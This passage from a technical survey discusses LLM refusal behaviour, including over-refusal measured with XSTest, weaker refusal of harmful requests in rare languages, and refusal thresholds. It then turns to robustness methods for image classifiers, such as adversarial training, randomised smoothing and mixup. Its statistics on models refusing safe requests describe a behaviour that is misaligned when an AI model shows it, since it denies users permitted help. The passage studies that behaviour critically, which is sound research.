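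The scoring also hides partial responses. Gondil first sorted the responses into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, then merged them into two categories. Counting only full refusals as refusals lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2's predictions from 88.9% to 56.8%. Evidently, many of its responses declined one part of a request and helped with another. When a request is acceptable in some respects, such a response may be better than full refusal or full compliance.

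A probe with an adjusted threshold can also draw the line between harmful and harmless requests in a different place from the model's own answers. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in widely used languages but only 43.9% in languages that are rare online. A score computed from the models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests in the rare languages. In most cases, it had a more than 85% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. But harmful requests scored lower overall in these languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models refuse.

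### Refusing harmless requests

Training a model to refuse more often can shift the boundary so that it also refuses harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. XSTest measures it with 250 safe requests that contain words or topics associated with harmful ones. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues used this test while training Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics.

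Training the model only on examples of refusal raised its refusal rate for the targeted political requests from 9.5% to 84.8%. It also cut unsafe responses on three broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%. But the model then refused 74% of the safe XSTest requests (185 of 250), up from 2% before training. A model that refused everything would produce no unsafe responses, so López-Ávila and colleagues don't treat the drop in unsafe responses as a separate gain in safety.

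Adding examples of harmless requests with helpful answers reduced over-refusal. In a matched comparison, the over-refusal rate was 5.2% when Qwen3-8B had written the answers itself and 15.2% when they came from elsewhere. Safety training need not cause high over-refusal, since ThinkSafe, an earlier method for the same model, reports a rate of 1.2% on XSTest.

To shape the boundary more directly, the team generated pairs of requests on the same political topic, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The pairs resemble contrast sets, except that a program writes them. The team tested the result on 1,539 further pairs, which came from a different collection of requests:

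| Training | Refused on the harmful side | Refused on the harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Without boundary pairs | 91.9% | 32.9% |
| With boundary pairs | 87.7% | 4.2% |

The boundary pairs seem to have taught the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just to refuse less often. In this table, d′ rises from 1.84 to 2.89. If the model had only become more reluctant to refuse, with d′ still at 1.84, cutting refusals of harmless requests to 4.2% would have lowered refusals of harmful ones to about 54%. This estimate assumes that the model's tendency to refuse follows normal distributions of equal width for harmful and harmless requests.

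However, the same program wrote the training and test pairs, so the model may have learned some patterns in that program's writing. An automatic judge, WildGuard, both filtered the training responses and scored the refusals. The experiment also covers one topic and one small model, and the researchers used their policy to decide in advance which side of the line each request was on. The experiment shows that a model can learn a finer line that someone else has drawn.

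### Does a vague category need a line?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a word has several legitimate readings and a language model adopts one without the debate people usually use to settle what the word means. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", to comply with a state law. Labelling every book either "allowed" or "banned" hides which ones were borderline.

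People and institutions make such decisions too, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ because the same model may settle a question for a very large number of people, users often treat its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for appeal. They also consider hard cases useful. For example, researchers who sort interview passages into themes often set aside the passages that don't fit and later revise the themes to accommodate them. If a program immediately assigns every passage a theme, the researchers lose that reason to revise the themes.

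A rule that never gives an answer is of little use. Moderators have to leave a post up or take it down, and the people who must follow the rule need to know roughly where it applies. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be helpful, and object only when the choice causes one of the harms they describe.

A sharp line in behaviour is also compatible with a graded judgement. Suppose that p is the probability that a request is harmful, and that answering a harmful request is k times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Answering has an expected cost of kp and refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, so refusal is the better choice whenever

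p > 1 / (1 + k)

With k = 9, the model should refuse when p is above 10%. It would switch abruptly from answering to refusing at a point where most informed people would still call the request harmless. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the model treats a request as clearly harmful. A system could refuse and also record that p was only 0.12, so that a person could review the decision.

This answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to choose k, and a company that sets it privately decides a question the public might want to debate. A single probability also can't represent ambiguity. A value of 0.5 could mean that a post is a borderline case of emotional harm, or that it is clearly harmful to someone's reputation and clearly harmless in every other sense. In the second case, judging the post more carefully won't help until someone decides which kind of harm the rule covers.

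## Can training make classifiers behave better near category edges?

Training can reliably move a classifier's boundary farther from clear images, but this somewhat lowers accuracy on unaltered images. It can also make confidence change more gradually. Putting the boundary where people would put it is harder, because the most common methods give the classifier no information about where that is.

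### Adversarial training

Adversarial training deals with a boundary that lies too close. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average penalty L on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the penalty that remains after the worst permitted alteration δ to each image:

min_θ E[ max_(δ in S) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

S is the set of permitted alterations. For CIFAR-10, S usually contains every alteration that changes each pixel value by at most 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

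*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The inner search starts from a small random alteration, moves every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the penalty, and trims any change larger than 8/255. After ten of these steps, the program adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered image its original label. Each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

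Their best network learned from 500 million images, seven-eighths of them generated. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test photographs, and 73.71% after AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, altered them. The second figure is an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attack, because AutoAttack can miss alterations that would have caused an error.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench, whose newest entry dates from 2024, with ordinary networks. The table shows the most robust network on each benchmark:

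| Benchmark | Largest permitted alteration | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Best ordinary network, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

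Differences in architecture account for part of the gap in accuracy between robust and ordinary networks on unaltered images. On the first benchmark, the 98 robust networks were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network, but only 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Fewer than half of the latter comparisons used the same design. The smallest gap to the best ordinary network, 4.3 points, came from a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

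### Altered images that no longer fit their label

Some apparent failures under attack are reasonable answers. Three members of Bartoldson's team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered photographs that the team's best network had misclassified. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave it its original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels, and excluding them raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

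The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same photographs before any alteration, so some of the 727 were probably unclear from the start. But they did much worse on the altered versions, so an alteration of 8/255 evidently can change what people see. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. A network that kept its original answer on those images would be too invariant, like the MNIST networks whose answers stayed the same when one digit was changed into another.

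### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee about alterations that the attack didn't find. Randomised smoothing does, by changing how a network is used. The program makes many copies of an image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the top answer, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The majority answer then can't change within a Euclidean distance of

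R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With two categories, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, p_B is 0.1 and R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

The proof bounds how quickly the top answer can lose its lead as the image moves. For a given p_A, the worst case is a network whose boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the image's path. After a movement of length δ, the top answer keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ) of the probability, and the runner-up gets at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + δ/σ). These bounds are equal when δ = R. With two categories, R is given by the flat-boundary formula from the discussion of noise, −σ Φ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate 1 − p_A. The formula only estimates the distance to the boundary for an ordinary network, but it gives a guaranteed minimum for the majority vote.

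Many programs use a simpler radius, σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), which Cohen and colleagues (2019) proved valid whenever p_A is above one half. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that this radius is never larger than the one computed from both probabilities, since p_B can't exceed 1 − p_A. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, for example, the simpler radius is 0.13, about half the full radius of 0.27.

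Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the program counts votes and uses a cautious lower estimate, which is slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per ImageNet photograph, which comes to over 1,500 hours of processor time for 50,000 photographs. The number of copies also limits the radius. With 10,000 copies, even if all get the same answer, the lower estimate of p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.9993, so the simpler radius can't exceed 3.2σ.

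More noise therefore allows a larger radius, but it also makes images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tried to escape this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. A second smoothed network picks 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, and the guarantee extends only as far as both the choice of σ and the answer are certain to stay the same. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images that a system classified correctly with at least the stated radius:

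| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for every image | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 for every image | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 for every image | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasise that their system beats an earlier one that also varied the noise, by a relative 15.6% at radius 0.5. But it does slightly worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at every radius in the table up to 1.25, even though they had trained its classifier further. It does better only at large radii, which a fixed σ of 0.5 can't certify. Choosing the noise for each image also takes about 60% more computation.

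Smoothing makes the share of votes change gradually, at a rate that depends on the noise level σ. In the example of objects A and B, a network with its boundary at zero gives B a vote share of Φ(x/σ). At x = 0.5, where the true probability of B is 0.73, that share is 0.84 with σ = 0.5 and 0.60 with σ = 2. A vote share is therefore a calibrated confidence only if σ is tuned to the overlap between the categories.

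Smoothing can also move a boundary to the wrong place. Suppose a category occupies the measurements from −1 to 1 and another category surrounds it. With σ = 2, only 38% of noisy copies stay inside even for an object at the exact centre, so the majority vote never chooses the inner category. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a 2021 finding that smoothing shrinks decision regions and affects some categories' accuracy more than others'.

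### Mixup and label smoothing

Two methods that need fewer resources deal mainly with a slope that is too steep. Label smoothing spreads a small share ε of each label evenly over all categories. With ε = 0.1 and ten categories, the target is 0.91 for the labelled category and 0.01 for each of the others. The penalty is then lowest when the labelled category's logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5, so widening the gap further no longer reduces the penalty.

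But label smoothing applies the same rule to every image's label, so it lowers confidence most where the category is clearest and hardly changes it near the boundary. With two categories, ε = 0.1 and unlimited data, it replaces a true probability P with 0.9P + 0.05. For objects A and B, the target probability of B falls from 0.73 to 0.71 at x = 0.5, and from 0.998 to 0.948 at x = 3.

Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network on blends of two images and gives each blend a blended label:

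x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

The program draws the mixing weight λ at random between 0 and 1. A blend of 30% cat photograph and 70% dog photograph gets the target 0.3 for cat and 0.7 for dog, so the classifier's confidence should change steadily as the blend shifts from one photograph to the other.

That steady change isn't always right. If every blend of objects A and B used λ = 0.5, the best prediction of the blended labels at x = 1 would be 0.78 for B, although 88% of real objects there are Bs. Each halfway blend of an A and a B is labeled half A and half B, but the halfway point between an A at x = 0 and a B at x = 3 is x = 1.5, where nearly every real object is a B.

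An equal pixel blend of two photographs may not look like an equal mixture. Averaging halves the contrast of both images, so a white plane against a dark sky stays visible while a grey cat on a grey sofa nearly disappears. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (Collins, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) tested this by showing 81 people 2,070 blends of CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers told participants which two categories each blend contained and asked them to estimate the proportions.

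The median estimate followed an S-shaped curve and was close to 50% for equal blends, but estimates for individual blends could be far from the median. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. The question told people that two categories were present, so their estimates may understate how one-sided such pictures look to someone who has to name what they show.

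### One radius for every image

Adversarial training usually requires a classifier's answer to stay constant within the same distance of every image. This requirement is wrong wherever two real categories lie closer together than it allows. In the example of A and B, suppose the answer must stay constant within 0.5 of each object. With the boundary at zero, a B then counts as correct only if x is above 0.5, so the score falls from 84.1% to 69.1%, and no other boundary gives a higher score. If the required distance is more than 1, a classifier that gives every object the same answer scores best.

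*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2026) writes the error rate under attack as the ordinary error rate plus a penalty for correctly classified inputs that lie too close to the boundary. For a distance of 0.5, the 30.9% error rate under attack consists of 15.9% ordinary errors and 15.0% correctly classified inputs within 0.5 of the boundary. Adversarial training therefore resembles ordinary training with an added penalty for placing the boundary where there are many inputs, even when the categories really meet there.

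Robey and colleagues proposed a less strict requirement in 2022, that a classifier keep its answer for all but a share p of random alterations. Bungert and colleagues found that this doesn't penalise a misclassified input if nearly all its neighbours are classified correctly, and corrected it by counting ordinary errors separately. But tolerating changed answers for even a small share of random alterations gives up most of the protection against deliberately chosen ones. In 3,072 dimensions, a flat boundary can be so close to an input that an alteration of about 2% of the permitted Euclidean size can reach it, while only 10% of random alterations cross it.

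Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proposed letting the distance vary with the separation between categories in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021). Their ideal classifier gives the best possible answer to every input that can occur in the data, and gives any other input the same answer as the nearest input that can occur. For each input x that can occur, it must give the same answer at every point closer to x than to any input with a different best answer. For A and B, an object at x = 3 must keep its answer down to 1.5, but one at x = 0.2 only down to 0.1. The accuracy stays at 84.1%.

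They proved that this classifier is always as accurate as the Bayes classifier, and that no equally accurate classifier can keep its output constant over a larger region around every input. They also proved that some simple methods approach it as the training set grows. One is to take a vote among the k nearest training examples, provided that k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples. The proofs don't cover neural networks. For photographs, the proposal also needs a distance measure that reflects meaning, since the image with the closest pixel values often shows something else.

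### Does class overlap limit robustness?

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that overlap between categories limits the robust accuracy any classifier can reach. They reason that requiring the same answer everywhere near an input spreads that input's label over its neighbours. They represent this by blurring each category's distribution over the permitted distance. Blurring can't reduce the overlap between two distributions and usually increases it.

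For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 2/255, the estimated ceiling on certified accuracy is 67.49%. Certified accuracy counts only images whose answer a program can prove constant. The best result rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which by this estimate is most of the improvement that was possible.

The general point is sound, as the example of A and B shows, but the number is doubtful. Zhang and Sun estimated the distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every image and adds up the bumps. In 3,072 dimensions, the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. The actual training images are well separated. Changing two images from different categories by 2/255 each would close less than a tenth of the smallest gap that Burfitt and colleagues found. Zhang and Sun answer such objections by pointing out that photographs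 lose information, and that people's labels disagree on over a third of CIFAR-10 test images.

The formula also counts errors on the blurred distributions instead of the real ones, which can make the ceiling too low. Suppose A's measurements are spread evenly from −1.5 to −0.5 and B's from 0.5 to 1.5. A classifier with its boundary at zero withstands every change smaller than 0.5, so its robust accuracy is 100%, but the formula gives a ceiling of 87.5% for that distance.

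Results from adversarial training support the same conclusion. The best network in Bunzel's comparison kept 75.28% accuracy under changes of up to 8/255, four times the distance in Zhang and Sun's calculation. That accuracy was measured with attacks rather than proved, so it could be too high. But for Zhang and Sun's ceiling to hold, AutoAttack would have had to miss a successful alteration for nearly 8% of all test images.

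### Results on borderline and atypical inputs

Accuracy under attack and certified radius both measure behaviour on altered copies of labelled images. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones offer some evidence about borderline inputs in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they found the closest weighted average of images from another category. In 132 cases, this average was within 1.375 of the original image, which is half the smallest distance between two training images of different categories. Most of these 132 averages were blurred pictures with no clearly recognisable object.

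They then compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. When the ordinary networks gave such a picture the original image's category, their average confidence ranged from 0.84 to 0.91 across the four pairs shown. Three of the adversarially trained networks averaged 0.54 to 0.64, which suits an unclear picture better. The fourth averaged 0.98. It was trained with a method that sets a separate distance for each image, but one network isn't enough to show that the method caused the high confidence. The lower figures don't prove that the other three networks recognise unclear pictures, because a network that had become less confident about everything would also produce them.

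Making a classifier less confident also doesn't put its boundary in the right place. Among the adversarially trained classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested, the more robust ones agreed with people no better than the less robust ones.

Collins and colleagues tested mixup by measuring the cross-entropy between networks' probabilities and the human votes in CIFAR-10H. Adding the 2,070 blends to 7,000 ordinary training photographs lowered the cross-entropy from 2.02 to 1.65. Replacing mixup's labels with people's average estimates gave a worse result, 1.78, but also using people's stated uncertainty gave 1.48. This suggests that people's uncertainty is more useful than their placement of the midpoint. However, most of the test photographs are clear, so the lower average may come mainly from the networks being less overconfident on those.

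In Kohli's experiments, training on human votes helped networks learn which inputs people dispute, but label smoothing didn't.

The results on atypical inputs are mixed. Kienitz and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 plus about 26,600 of the weighted averages, labelling each with the category of its original image, much as adversarial training would. Accuracy rose by 5 to 8 percentage points on images with four kinds of noise and by 10 points on images with Gaussian blur, but fell by 3 to 5 points on images with zoom blur, defocus blur, glass distortion or altered brightness. People can still recognise most images altered in these ways.
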